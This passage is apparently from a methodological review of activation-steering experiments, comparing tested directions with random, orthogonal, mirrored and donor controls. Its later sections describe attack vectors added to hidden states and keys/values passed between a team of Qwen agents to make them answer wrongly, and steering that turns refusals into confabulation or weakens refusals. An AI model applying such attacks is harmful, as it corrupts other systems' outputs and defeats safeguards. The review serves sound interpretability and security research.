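They also accept that plateaus may have nothing to do with error correction. A model could have learned to be generally robust to small changes, so that activations within broad regions lead to similar outputs. Or it could move slightly unusual activations back to the curved surface where real ones lie, without using a fixed set of feature directions. Either account could be broadly consistent with the measurements. The difference between concept directions and controls would remain, but it would no longer be evidence that the model computes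 in superposition.

### Adding a vector and rotating an activation

Most steering methods add a vector to an activation, which usually changes both the activation's length and its direction. If an activation has length 20, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns it by 26.6 degrees and makes it 12 per cent longer. Adding a vector of the same length along the activation makes it 50 per cent longer without turning it. As Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) note in *Activation plateaus*, a vector of fixed length also turns a short activation more than a long one. For example, a perpendicular vector of length 10 would turn an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees.

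"Matched norm" can mean that the added vectors have equal length or that the resulting activations do. Rotating the same activation by the same angle in two different directions matches both the distance moved and the final length, whereas adding two vectors of equal length matches only the distance moved. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their test with added vectors, and the exponent for contrast pairs stayed above 2, so their result does not depend on rotation.

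Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changes of length and direction that moved an activation equally far. They either multiplied an activation h by 1 + δ/|h| or 1 − δ/|h|, chosen at random, or rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction by

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2|h|²)).

Both changes move the activation a distance δ. If |h| is 20 and δ is 5, one change makes the activation 25 per cent longer or shorter, and the other turns it by 14.4 degrees. Vardhan and Teja perturbed every token at each of layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M and measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. The loss without perturbations was 4.107.

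| Distance moved (δ) | Rise in loss from changing length | Rise in loss from rotating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

The ratio is large at δ = 1, but the rotation raises the loss only modestly there. The ratio falls at larger distances partly because the loss after rotation has little room left to rise. It already reaches 11.2 at δ = 10, while guessing uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens would give 10.8. In the last row, the perturbation no longer changes only the length. Activations at these layers are typically 15 to 25 long, and shortening one of length 15 by 20 reverses its direction.

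The ranking reversed on a test of grammar, in which the model should give "The dogs run" a higher probability than "The dogs runs". At δ = 5, changing the length cut accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent, while rotation, which had raised the loss more than five times as much, cut it only to 87.9. A single measure of damage can therefore mislead about which perturbation is more disruptive. Part of the reversal could depend on the random choices made within each pair of sentences, since a disturbance that affects both sentences equally largely cancels when their probabilities are compared.

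The two perturbations, rotating the activations and changing their length, are equal in size only where Vardhan and Teja apply them. At δ = 5, rotation had moved the activations 35.9 from their original values by layer 15, compared with 12.7 for changes of length. By the final layer, the distances were 123.8 and 38.9. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this growing gap contributes to the difference in loss. They used only five random seeds. They also tested only random rotations, so the results may not carry over to rotations towards a feature.

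The pattern in the loss also depends on the model. At δ = 2, rotation did 56.8 times as much damage as changing the length in Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, changing the length did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect that this is because of how the models rescale activations, since TinyLlama uses RMSNorm while the others use LayerNorm. One RMSNorm model isn't enough to establish this, because TinyLlama differs from the others in many ways. The comparison also uses the same absolute distance in every model, which may be a much larger fraction of the activation's length in one than in another. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models also use RMSNorm, so the Pythia results may not apply to them.

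Keeping an activation's length fixed during steering can itself harm the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models. Simple classifiers could detect these concepts about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the full activation, and did little better than chance from its length. But when Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until their cosine similarity with the concept direction was 0.7, keeping the length fixed often greatly increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Making the rotated activations 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

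They suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length can hold less of the other information the model needs. If an activation starts out perpendicular to the concept direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks its original content to 71 per cent of its size. Lengthening the result by 20 per cent restores that to 86 per cent. Adding enough of the concept vector to reach the same cosine keeps all of the original content but makes the activation 40 per cent longer. In the superellipse test, rotations by the same angle shrink the original content equally, whether they go towards a pure direction or a mixture. Comparing a rotated activation with one that has a vector added to it would confuse the effect of the concept with the effect of losing original content.

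## Wrong answers caused by rewording a question: orthogonal, mirrored and donor controls

Researchers can also test a direction by using it to undo a failure. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) studies multiple-choice questions that two language models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after a rewording. The perturbation is the difference between a model's activations for the original and reworded questions, so it comes from ordinary text.

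*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that scores fell significantly on nearly all tasks and for nearly all models when prompts kept their meaning but used different vocabulary.

Hu and colleagues took 500 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and reworded each in six ways. One way was to rearrange a sentence to stress one part, as in "It was radium that Curie discovered". They recorded how far the right option scored above the highest-scoring wrong one, a margin that is negative when the model answers wrongly. Qwen answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of their 2,394 rewordings wrong, or 8.1 per cent. Gemma got 185 of 2,568 wrong, or 7.2 per cent, again counting only rewordings of questions it had first answered correctly.

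Some rewordings may have changed the question. Three of the six kinds of rewording did not pass an AI-assisted check of whether a sample preserved the task. But Qwen failed on 7.4 per cent of the rejected rewordings and 8.6 per cent of the accepted ones, so changed questions probably do not explain most of the failures.

### Repair as the reverse of attack

Let h_C be the activation for the original question and h_T the activation for the reworded one, both at the last token of the prompt after layer 54 of Qwen's 64 layers. Hu and colleagues call the original run clean. Their repair replaces h_T with

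h_T + s(h_C − h_T),

where s = 0 changes nothing and s = 1 inserts the clean activation. If this move restores the right answer and equally long moves in other directions do not, its direction must matter.

Moving the activation a quarter of the way to its clean value repaired 17.6 per cent of the 187 failures, moving it halfway repaired 51.3 per cent, and replacing it with the clean activation repaired 80.7 per cent. The other failures remained because the edit changes only one token's activation, and later layers still use the activations of all the other reworded tokens.

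Repairing a failure and causing one provide different evidence. Suppose a model answers correctly only if two components both work. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, but if a rewording has corrupted both, repairing just one leaves the answer wrong. If either component is enough by itself, repairing one restores the answer, but corrupting just one does not break it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses such examples to show that a successful repair means the restored activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while a successful attack means the original activation was necessary. The paper also points out that a clean activation contains the results of every earlier layer. A repair at layer 54 therefore does not show that the fault arose there.

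In Qwen, moving halfway to the clean activation repaired about half of the failures, whereas moving by the same fraction of the original difference in the opposite direction broke only 9.6 per cent of 187 reworded questions that Qwen had answered correctly.

### Equal displacement and gain, different answers

Before testing repairs, Hu and colleagues looked for measurements that would predict which rewordings fail. Three worked well together: the margin on the original question, the length of the displacement at layer 52, and the gain, which is the displacement's length at layer 54 divided by its length at layer 52. In Qwen, a risk score calculated from these numbers was higher for a failed rewording than for a successful one about 95 per cent of the time. This held even for questions and kinds of rewording left out when fitting the score.

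These numbers still cannot determine the answer, as a short proposition shows. Let δ_a and δ_b be the displacements at layers 52 and 54, and write

δ_b = (1 + q)δ_a + r,

where r is perpendicular to δ_a. By Pythagoras' theorem,

|δ_b|² = (1 + q)²|δ_a|² + |r|².

Rotating r to another direction perpendicular to δ_a leaves the displacement's length and the gain unchanged. But if the margin changes by g · δ_b, the rotation can change the margin whenever g has a component perpendicular to δ_a.

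For example, let δ_a = (3, 0), q = 0 and g = (−0.5, 0.5), and let the original margin be 2. If r = (0, 4), the displacement at layer 54 is (3, 4) and the new margin is 2 − 1.5 + 2 = 2.5. If r = (0, −4), the displacement is (3, −4) and the new margin is 2 − 1.5 − 2 = −1.5. Both displacements have length 5 and gain 5/3, but only the second makes the answer wrong.

The proposition shows only that this can happen, so Hu and colleagues tested whether it does in Qwen. They used 44 questions for which one rewording had failed and another had succeeded. In the failed run, they turned r towards its direction in the successful run and kept q and the length of r fixed. This repaired 33 of the 44 failures (75 per cent), while turning r by the same angle towards random directions repaired about 39 per cent. In the opposite experiment, turning r towards its direction in the failed run made 34 per cent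 of the correct answers wrong, compared with about 1 per cent for random directions.

Direction therefore affects the answer even when displacement and gain stay the same. But both runs used the same question and options, so the direction from the successful run may just have encoded the letter of the right answer.

### Random, orthogonal and mirrored directions

Hu and colleagues selected 72 of Qwen's failures, 12 from each kind of rewording, and moved each activation halfway to its clean counterpart. They compared this with moves of the same length in eight isotropic random directions and eight random directions orthogonal to the direction of the clean activation.

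| Direction of the move | Failures repaired | Mean change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the clean activation | 51.4% | +2.153 |
| Random | 2.78% | +0.013 |
| Random, orthogonal to the clean direction | 1.56% | −0.005 |

The clean direction improved the margin by 2.140 more than random directions did (bootstrap interval 1.729 to 2.594) and by 2.158 more than orthogonal directions did (1.747 to 2.589). It beat the average random move in 70 of the 72 cases and the average orthogonal move in all 72.

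The orthogonal control adds little to the random one, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is already almost perpendicular to the clean direction. Requiring orthogonality would be more useful for real difference vectors, which can overlap considerably with the clean direction.

Random vectors were much more successful in the experiment that turned r, probably because turning r in any direction removed part of a harmful displacement. In the equal-norm test, a random vector leaves that displacement in place and adds to it. The random baseline also varies between tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) asked models to answer arithmetic problems without showing their working, and inserted activations from runs of step-by-step reasoning. When random vectors of the same norm replaced the activations that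 had led to a right answer, 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer.

The equal-norm test has a confound that more random vectors cannot remove. For a move of fixed length, the clean direction brings the activation closer to the clean state than any other direction can. Let D be the original distance, s the length of the move as a fraction of D, and θ the angle between the move and the clean direction. The new distance is

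D√(1 + s² − 2s cos θ).

With s = 0.5, moving the activation in the clean direction halves its distance from the clean state, while moving it in an orthogonal direction increases that distance by 12 per cent. Qwen's answer might therefore depend only on this distance.

Another experiment on the same 72 failures makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Hu and colleagues moved each failure's activation the same distance toward the clean activation at each of six layers. At layer 40, the move covered half of the gap between the two activations and improved the margin by 0.023. At layer 54, where the gap was larger, the move covered only about 12 per cent of it but improved the margin by 0.465. Closing more of the gap doesn't necessarily improve the margin more, although activations at different layers are not directly comparable.

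Gemma provided a more direct test. Hu and colleagues edited activations at layer 38, then measured how far the activations at layer 45 were from their clean values. They took clean-minus-reworded differences from other questions as donor directions. For a donor direction u and the recipient's own clean direction e, both of length 1, they constructed a mirror direction:

u_mirror = 2(e · u)e − u.

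The mirrored control keeps the part of u along e, the direction towards the clean activation, and reverses the rest. If e = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the mirror is (0.6, −0.8). Moves of the same length along u and its mirror end at the same distance from the clean activation. If only that distance mattered, the two moves would have the same effect.

In 38 of 48 reworded questions, mirrors of donors from other kinds of rewording brought the layer-45 activation closer to its clean value than the donors themselves did. Half of the 48 questions were failures. The average difference was 1.50. Distance from the clean activation at layer 38 therefore does not determine what later layers do. The artificial mirrors' advantage over the real donor directions also counts against the idea that donors reveal a shared direction for correcting errors.

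The mirrors' advantage did not extend to the answers. Across the 24 failures, donor directions repaired the answer in 10 of 192 trials and mirrors in 8 of 192. Even the clean direction repaired only 3 of 24, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether matched directions differ in how well they restore answers.

The clean direction has no perpendicular part to reverse, so it is also its own mirror. The Gemma experiment shows that distance is an incomplete description, but it cannot remove the confound from the 51.4 per cent result in Qwen. Matching moves by their final distance from the clean activation, instead of by their length, could remove it. A move of 0.5D at 60 degrees to the clean direction ends about 0.87D from the clean activation, as does a move of 0.13D along the clean direction. If the shorter move repaired more answers, ending closer to the clean activation could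 not be the reason.

### A negative first result and a revised rule

Replacing a whole activation cannot show which part of a layer carries the effect, so Hu and colleagues next edited individual components of Qwen's layers 53 and 54: the attention outputs, which bring in information from other tokens, and the feedforward outputs. They used questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading comprehension, with three kinds of rewording.

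They took one component's output on the original question and subtracted its output on the reworded one. To repair an answer, they added this difference to the reworded run. To attack one, they subtracted it from the original run. The score averages the rise in margin from the repair and the fall from the attack, then subtracts the same average for random vectors of matched length. For each kind of rewording, they chose the component using other questions and the other two kinds of rewording. The tests covered 244 rewordings in total.

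All three scores were close to zero, and their intervals included zero: −0.172 to 0.031 for changes of grammar, −0.028 to 0.091 for added irrelevant text and −0.151 to 0.346 for changes of vocabulary. Only three of the 244 rewordings had caused a failure, and the edit repaired none of those failures. The edit brought the activation leaving layer 54 about 10 per cent closer to its clean value, which is further evidence that moving closer to the clean state does not necessarily improve the answer.

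The average may have been so small because a rewording can make a question easier as well as harder, and moving towards the clean activation undoes either effect. In their earlier data, the score for layer 54's attention output, without the random control, was 0.375 among correct answers whose margin the rewording had lowered and −0.400 among those whose margin it had raised.

Hu and colleagues therefore changed the rule to choose a component by its effect on failures, and froze the rule before testing 250 new questions. It selected layer 54's attention output. The correction repaired 13 of the 27 failures on the new questions, while none of the 108 random draws repaired a failure.

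| Kind of rewording | First test, all rewordings | New questions, all rewordings | New questions, failures only | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.069 | −0.017 | 0.583 | 2 of 6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.030 | 0.106 | 1.200 | 5 of 10 |
| Vocabulary | 0.094 | 0.091 | 1.369 | 6 of 11 |

The intervals for failures exclude zero, while those for all rewordings still include it. Hu and colleagues reported the negative first result, so readers can see that the correction has no clear benefit on average and that the claim about failures came from a revised hypothesis. They had also set a minimum of 20 failures per kind for a firm interpretation, and no kind reached it.

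A positive score among failures is partly a result of selection. In every failure, the rewording lowered the margin, so undoing part of the rewording should usually raise it again. One component's output at one token was enough to restore almost half of the answers, which is more informative. The random draws do little to explain this success because they contain nothing from the original question, including its answer.

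### Donors with the same answer letter

A small check suggested that the correction might encode the letter of the right answer. Hu and colleagues reordered the options in 13 cases but kept the correction from the original order. In one case, the right answer moved from D to B, and Qwen chose B with a margin of 5.75. The old correction switched Qwen's choice to D and lowered the margin to −0.50.

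This is plausible given how models answer such questions. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) swapped activations between versions of a question that differed only in the position of the right answer. They found that attention at the last token in a few middle layers largely determines which letter the model chooses. Hu and colleagues edited the same kind of component at the same token, but in later layers.

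Their next control used donors from other questions with the same right letter. They showed Qwen each question with its options in four orders, shifting the options by one place each time. They kept only the 189 questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders with the original wording. Rewording these questions produced 37 failures, counting each order separately. For each failure, they compared the question's own correction with four same-letter donors, four donors with a different right letter and four random directions. They adjusted every control so that the edit had the same length as the question's own correction and left the attention output with the same norm.

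| Direction added | Failures repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own correction | 16 of 37 | 43.2% |
| Another question's, same right letter | 10 of 148 | 6.8% |
| Another question's, different right letter | 4 of 148 | 2.7% |
| Random | 0 of 148 | 0% |

Same-letter donors are a more informative control than random directions, which would probably repair almost nothing under any of the competing explanations. The donors come from real text and from the same subtraction as the tested correction. If the correction worked only by promoting the right letter, and the donors promoted it equally well, they should have repaired about as many failures. Unlike random directions, they repaired some, but far fewer than the question's own correction. That correction's combined repair and attack score also exceeded the average for same-letter donors in all 37 cases.

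The donor comparison is still a weak test of the correction. Hu and colleagues did not require the donors' own rewordings to have caused failures, and only 11 of the 357 rewordings in the earlier collection had done so. If Qwen answers B to both versions of a donor question, subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they share, including a preference for B. A failed question's own correction is the difference between a run where Qwen favours the right letter and one where it favours a wrong letter, so it should promote the right letter much more strongly than a donor's correction does. A stricter control would use a donor from another failed question with the same right and wrong letters.

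A mismatched donor can also fail because it disrupts the model. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studied prompts that redefine a word and restored activations at three tokens. When the activation for the new meaning came from another prompt, recovery fell in all 142 cases. But the donor lowered the competing answer's score at least as much as the intended answer's. Reporting the scores of all the options would show whether a donor lacks the relevant information or does broader damage.

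A large gap between matched and mismatched donors can count against a claim. In *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer*, Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images of Thai text to test whether they knew the answers but could not express them in Thai. For questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered wrongly, they inserted the activation from the English version of the same question, and 43.0 per cent of the new outputs at least partly matched the English answer. With an English activation from a different question, only 4.4 per cent did. Both kinds of donor made the model write mostly in Latin script, so matching the question affected the answer but not the switch of language. The matched activation could have supplied the answer, so the improvement did not show that the model already knew it.

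The same caution applies to the 16 repairs in Qwen. They show that the correction contains something specific to the question, but they don't show that the model's activations still contained the right answer after the rewording.

### Why the option orders matter

The four orders also let Hu and colleagues look for a universal failure direction, one that makes the model fail regardless of the question's layout. A direction that favoured one letter would cause errors in the three orders where that letter is wrong. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of this pattern from Phi-3-mini, which chose A in all four orders when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, although "heat" was at A in only one. A direction that favoured the content of a wrong option would cause errors in all four orders.

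Qwen's failures fit neither pattern. Of the 32 rewordings that made Qwen fail at least once, 28 did so under only a single ordering of the options. Three caused failures under two orderings and one under three, but no rewording made Qwen fail under all four. This rules out a direction that is enough by itself to cause these failures in every order. A shared direction could still lower the margin a little in every order and change the answer only where the margin was already small. Comparing the change in margin across all four orders would test this.

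Each correction was also specific to one order of the answer options, because Hu and colleagues calculated a new clean activation for every order. They did not test whether a correction calculated for one order works in another. When they inserted the whole attention output from the original order into a run with rearranged options, Qwen chose the letter that had been right in the original order in 24.8 per cent of 1,614 cases, compared with 0.5 per cent without the edit. These edits were typically about five times as large as the matched corrections, so their size may account for some of the errors.

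Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether the activations of attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention layers, transfer between prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one head damaged the model's ability to add and subtract clock times, and restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Moving the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. An activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the increase did not depend on the activation coming from an addition prompt. The head's activation could repair its own prompt without carrying an instruction to add that worked in another.

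## When random vectors change behaviour too: language steering and attacks on agents

In Qwen3-32B, a question's own correction could often repair a wrong answer, but random vectors of the same length repaired none. In other cases, some random vectors push a model towards the behaviour that the tested vector was meant to cause, so the experimenter has to ask how much larger the tested vector's effect is.

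Alexander Turner and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* (2023). They subtracted the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and compared the resulting vector with a random one of the same norm. At the ordinary strength, the random vector made no visible difference to GPT-2-XL's text. At ten times that strength, it changed the text noticeably, but the text stayed coherent. The anger vector changed next-token probabilities less than the random vector did, so a vector can clearly affect behaviour without changing those probabilities much overall.

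### English as a fallback

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven language models between English, Chinese and Spanish. For each pair of languages, Srivastav found a direction that separates the activations of translated sentences, then added it to the residual stream at the last prompt token and at every generated token. The control was a random vector of the same length.

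In Qwen 3.5-2B, the random vector did almost nothing. Given English text, the unsteered model wrote almost no Chinese. The language direction raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, while the random vector raised it to only 0.027. With Chinese text, the share was 0.890 without steering, 0.001 with the language direction and 0.866 with the random vector.

In some larger Qwen models, however, random vectors also caused substantial drift towards English, although the language direction still had a stronger effect. Srivastav concludes that researchers should judge a direction against the model's background sensitivity rather than expect random vectors to have no effect.

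A vector can make a model write in English without representing English. When Srivastav removed the language component from the activations at the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, the share of Chinese characters fell from 0.890 to 0.176. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English. If a model needs some internal signal to stay in Chinese, any disturbance that damages the signal could have the same result. The score also counts only Chinese characters, so broken text in Latin script would look like successful steering towards English.

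Let b be the rate of a behaviour without steering, r the rate with random vectors and s the rate with the tested vector. The raw effect then splits into two parts:

s − b = (r − b) + (s − r).

Only the second part is evidence about the direction. Suppose one model writes English 5 per cent of the time unsteered, 60 per cent with random vectors and 95 per cent with the language direction. In another model, the three rates are 5, 5 and 40 per cent. The raw effects are 90 and 35 points, but the language direction beats random vectors by 35 points in both models. In the first model, however, no direction could have beaten random vectors by more than 40 points, so a lower dose would give a fairer test.

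The same reasoning applies to one of Srivastav's main findings, that steering towards English is easier than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5 per cent of outputs steered from Chinese to English reached the target language without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6 per cent from English to Chinese. If random vectors also send a model towards English, the language direction does not account for all of this gap. Steering between Chinese and Spanish was not consistently easier one way than the other, which is what we would expect if English is the model's fallback language.

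The gradient calculation for small perturbations cannot explain a consistent drift, because the first-order effects of random vectors average to zero. What remains comes from curvature. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, a random vector of length r changes f on average by about

r² tr(H) / (2d),

where tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries. The average effect grows with the square of the dose, so random vectors can look neutral in a test at low strength and push the model one way at higher strength.

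### A random effect in the opposite direction

Subtracting the random effect can also make a result look stronger. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct towards or away from social events, such as a new alliance or a quarrel, as it wrote stories. They took the steering direction from a linear classifier that predicts whether the next event will be social. Each condition had 100 stories, and another language model labelled the events in each one. The control was one random vector, perpendicular to the tested direction and of the same length.

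The table shows changes in the average share of social events, in percentage points. The effects of random vectors at strengths 4 and 8 were calculated by subtracting the published comparisons.

| Strength | Towards social, against no steering | Away from social, against no steering | Random, against no steering | Towards social, against random | Away from social, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
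| 4 | +5.85 | −5.62 | −2.75 | +8.60 | −2.86 |
| 8 | +3.60 | −13.69 | −3.05 | +6.65 | −10.64 |
| 16 | +17.13 | −24.36 | −6.58 | +23.70 | −17.78 |
| 32 | +26.07 | −32.70 | −7.81 | +33.88 | −24.88 |

At the two highest strengths, the random vector clearly lowered the share of social events. The tested direction could still raise or lower that share relative to either baseline, no steering or the random vector. At strengths 16 and 32, pushing away from social events had the larger effect when compared with no steering, but pushing towards them had the larger effect when compared with the random vector.

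The choice of baseline matters even more at strength 8. Steering towards social events raised their share by only 3.60 points over no steering, which could easily be chance (p = 0.153 after correction). The difference from the random vector was 6.65 points and statistically significant (p = 0.0063), but nearly half of it comes from the random vector lowering the share. A claim that steering increases a behaviour should therefore hold in comparisons with both no steering and random vectors.

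Jung and colleagues acknowledge that one random direction is a limited control. It may have lowered the score because any push of that size does, or because this particular vector happened to point away from social events. The two steered conditions give another estimate of what a push does regardless of its sign, because averaging their effects cancels whatever reverses when the vector changes sign. The average is (17.13 − 24.36)/2, or −3.6 points, at strength 16 and −3.3 points at strength 32. Both values lie within the 95 per cent intervals for the random effect. A push of this size therefore probably lowers the score by a few points by itself, while the part of the steering effect that changes sign is 20.7 points at strength 16 and 29.4 at strength 32.

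### Doses above the activation's own length

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for a dose threshold. Small models asked about events after their training data ends sometimes refuse and sometimes confabulate, meaning they give a confident wrong answer. Kazei pushed the activation of the last prompt token in Qwen3-1.7B along a direction that separates the two responses.

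One test used 30 questions that the model normally refuses. Pushing the activation away from refusal by 0.3 times its norm left 6 to 12 refusals, depending on which of three methods produced the direction. Each of three random vectors of the same length left 29 or 30. So did a direction from a classifier that Kazei trained on shuffled labels, which was fitted the same way but without the concept.

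At about 1.2 times the norm, one of the three random vectors turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers, while the main refusal direction turned 23. An experiment with only this random vector would therefore have found just a modest difference. If the other two random vectors had no effect, averaging all three would give a random rate of 18 per cent and hide the first one's large effect.

A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one of relative length ρ and rescaling the result to the original norm shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + ρ²) of its size. That leaves 96 per cent when the added vector is 0.3 times the activation's norm and 64 per cent when it is 1.2 times. Kazei therefore restricted the main conclusions to added vectors no longer than the activation.

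Even below that level, the random vectors affected how answers began. Among questions that Qwen normally answered wrongly, 10 per cent of unsteered answers began with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of". Random vectors of up to 0.9 times the norm raised this to as much as 40 per cent, but no more than 13 per cent of the full answers were refusals, so a small disturbance can change the first word without making the model refuse.

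Kazei's first experiment steered Gemma 2 2B with vectors 6 to 25 times as long as the activations and turned up to 87 per cent of wrong answers into refusals. In a second experiment, steering along the refusal direction at 0.31 times the activation norm turned 30 per cent into refusals, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for two random vectors. At 0.92 times the norm, the refusal direction produced 40 per cent and random vectors up to 20 per cent. The refusal direction still had more effect than random vectors, but the original 87 per cent greatly overstated how much of the effect was specific to it. Korznikov and colleagues reported in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) that random steering also weakened refusals in several open models.

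### Attack vectors in a team of agents

Random vectors can also cause failures in systems where several models work together. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a team of four Qwen3-4B agents that pass internal states to one another instead of written messages. They tried to make the team answer school mathematics problems wrongly by adding attack vectors either to an agent's hidden activations or to the attention keys and values it passes to the next agent.

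For each attack, Wang and colleagues ran a control with the same agent, component, layer and strength, but replaced the attack vector with random vectors of equal norm. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly under the attack, then the average for three random vectors. With no added vector, the team of agents answered 87.0% of problems correctly.

| Agent | Hidden activations | Keys only | Values only | Keys and values |
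|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 69.3 / 90.3 | 69.9 / 85.3 | 86.3 / 92.3 | 43.4 / 87.9 |
| Critic | 86.7 / 92.6 | 65.5 / 92.6 | 88.5 / 92.6 | 48.7 / 90.4 |
| Refiner | 87.3 / 91.4 | 61.1 / 90.9 | 88.5 / 92.3 | 49.6 / 72.3 |

The team's score was lower with the attack vector than the average with random vectors in all 12 combinations, by a mean of 18.8 percentage points. In five of them, the attack barely hurt the team, whose score stayed within 1.5 points of the clean run's 87.0. The gaps of about 4 to 6 points there arose because the random runs scored above the clean run. In the other seven, the gap averaged 29 points, which is much stronger evidence that the direction matters.

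Ten of the 12 random averages exceed the clean score. Random vectors are unlikely to improve arithmetic so reliably, so the runs may not have used the same questions. Scores of 43.4, 48.7 and 61.1 per cent match 49, 55 and 69 right answers out of 113, but no whole number of right answers out of 113 gives 87.0 per cent. Comparing attacked and random runs on the same questions, instead of measuring a raw drop from the clean score, avoids this problem.

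Wang and colleagues extended the random-vector control to 36 settings at weak, medium and strong doses. In 34 of them, the team's accuracy was lower with the attack vector than the average with random vectors. In one of these 34, accuracy was 59.3 with the attack vector and averaged 60.5 with random vectors, with a standard deviation of 46.4. Three scores of about 87, 87 and 7 would give those figures, so one random vector must have reduced accuracy to almost nothing. This setting still counts as a success for the attack, even though that random vector did far more damage.

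Wang and colleagues also gave the attack an advantage by searching for the layers and strengths at which it did the most damage, then testing the random vectors at those same settings. When they altered keys and values together, the most damaging setting cut accuracy to 43.4 per cent, but the median accuracy across settings was 81.0 per cent. On a new set of questions, attacks on the states passed between agents still caused 92 per cent of the original accuracy loss, so the search had not merely found settings that failed on particular questions. It could still have favoured layers where the attack vector works unusually well and random vectors do not.

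Wang and colleagues also made vectors from runs without any attack, including one set that contrasted successful runs with naturally unsuccessful ones. Accuracy stayed between 88 and 94 per cent when they used these vectors to alter keys and values together. These vectors come from real activity in the system, so a realistic direction alone does not explain the attack's effect.

### Wrong answers and broken output

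A team that answers 43 per cent of problems correctly may have been steered into particular mistakes, or it may have stopped working properly. To tell which, Wang and colleagues measured how often they could extract no answer from the output and how often the output was visibly garbled, which they counted as blank responses, long runs of underscores or a known fragment of corrupted text. For the mathematics problems, they excluded an attack from the main results if either rate exceeded 2 per cent. For programming problems, they allowed extraction to fail in up to 55 per cent of cases, because it often fails on normal code too. The programming results are therefore weaker evidence that an attack caused wrong answers rather than unusable ones.

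The check catches crude breakdowns but misses others. In the setting where one random vector nearly destroyed the team's accuracy, only 0.6 per cent of random runs lacked an answer and none were garbled. A badly damaged system can still print a number in the right place, so passing the check does not show that an attack causes a specific kind of error.

For more specific evidence, Wang and colleagues checked whether the vector made the team fail on the same questions as the written attack whose effect it was meant to reproduce. In the three attacks on keys and values together, 64 to 83 per cent of the vector's failures were on questions the team also got wrong under the written attack. A random choice of questions would have given 53 to 66 per cent, so the overlap was only about 1.2 times what chance predicts. The team might get hard questions wrong under any disturbance, which could produce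 an overlap of this size, so the failures under random vectors would be a better comparison than a random choice of questions.

In the language experiments, a separate task showed damage that the language score did not show. Srivastav tested Qwen 3.5-2B on 200 multiple-choice science questions in English and steered it towards Chinese.

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Usable answers | Correct answers |
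|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering is the best of the three when judged by language alone. With moderate steering, 92.5 per cent of the usable answers were correct, about the same as without steering, so most of the lost accuracy came from answers in the wrong format. This comparison may slightly favour the steered model, because the questions that produced unusable answers could have been harder than the rest.

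A tested direction can also have a larger effect than a random vector because it does more damage to the model's output. In a pilot on Gemma-4-31B, Jung and colleagues found that steering towards social events and steering away from them both lowered their share, by 11.68 and 13.88 points at strength 8. The labelling model rated 22 of 30 stories incoherent when steering towards social events and 29 of 30 when steering away, but none with the random vector. The direction clearly differed from a random one, but it did not control social events. An incoherent story with no recognisable events scored zero, so without the coherence check and the test in the opposite direction, the damage would have looked like successful steering away from social events.

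### When random vectors go unnoticed

Random vectors had very little effect in an experiment that added much larger vectors. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested whether models can report changes to their own activations. They showed a model ten labelled tokens and added a vector to the activation of one token or none. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". Each tested vector represented a concept and was the activation for one word minus the average activation for many words. The added vectors were three to six times as long as the original activation.

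The table gives percentages for prompts that labelled the positions with digits in order.

| Model | Concept vectors located correctly | Random vectors located correctly | Any position named, random vector | Any position named, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.34 | 0.84 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
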